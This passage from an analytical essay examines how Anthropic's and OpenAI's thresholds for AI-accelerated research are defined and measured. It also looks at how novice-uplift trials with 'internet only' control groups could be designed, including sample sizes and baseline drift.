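Only the scenario in which AI doubles the pace could meet the test. Anthropic confirmed in July that it wouldn't count AI that merely offsets a slowdown, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. This exclusion could leave the company less time to prepare. If AI multiplied progress by 2.6 and the slowdown ended, the pace would jump to about 34 points a year with no further improvement in AI's ability to do research.

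The undated baseline also depends on when Anthropic thinks AI's help became significant. Suppose progress reached 13 points a year without AI and 18 with modest help. If the company didn't consider that help significant, the threshold would rise from 26 points to 36. Anthropic could prevent this by naming the last year it counts as free of significant AI help.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that progress had not met the twofold test. AI may still have contributed a lot to research if it was offsetting a slowdown. An acceleration would also take time to confirm, because the uncertainty in a single model's score on Epoch's index is about as large as half a year of progress.

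OpenAI's comparable threshold, a fivefold increase over the pace of 2024, would probably be reached much later. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five years of progress in one year would multiply it by about 59,000. But the fixed year makes OpenAI's threshold easier to check, because AI-assisted progress after 2024 can't raise the baseline.

### What will "internet only" mean?

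In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person.

The trial gives no evidence that the mid-2025 models helped novices succeed. But with so few successes, it can't rule out a substantial effect. By a simple approximation, the true difference could be from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. A trial would need about 320 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

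The study's "internet only" group used the internet of its own time, whereas OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021. This gap will grow as search engines answer questions with AI and more web pages contain text written by models. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. If 40% of the "internet only" group get equally good AI help through a search engine, 7% of that group will succeed, and the measured benefit of the model will shrink from 5 percentage points to 3. If everyone in the group gets such help, the measured benefit will disappear.

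If a trial finds no difference between people with a new model and people with only what is freely available today, that could mean either that AI doesn't help or that it already helps everyone. A trial with three groups could tell these apart. One group would use only tools and information from 2021, a second would use whatever is freely available today, and the third would also have the new model. The difference between the first two groups would show how much freely available tools had already changed the risk, and the difference between the last two would show what the new model added.

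The 2021 group will become harder to recreate. Testers can block chatbots and supply saved web pages, but they can't easily find novices who have never learned anything from AI. For a 2023 baseline, testers can keep copies of open-weight models but need the developers' cooperation to run closed ones such as GPT-4. Testers could run large comparison groups now and keep the results for later trials. They would also need to record who took part, their training and the tools they used, so that later researchers could recruit similar people.
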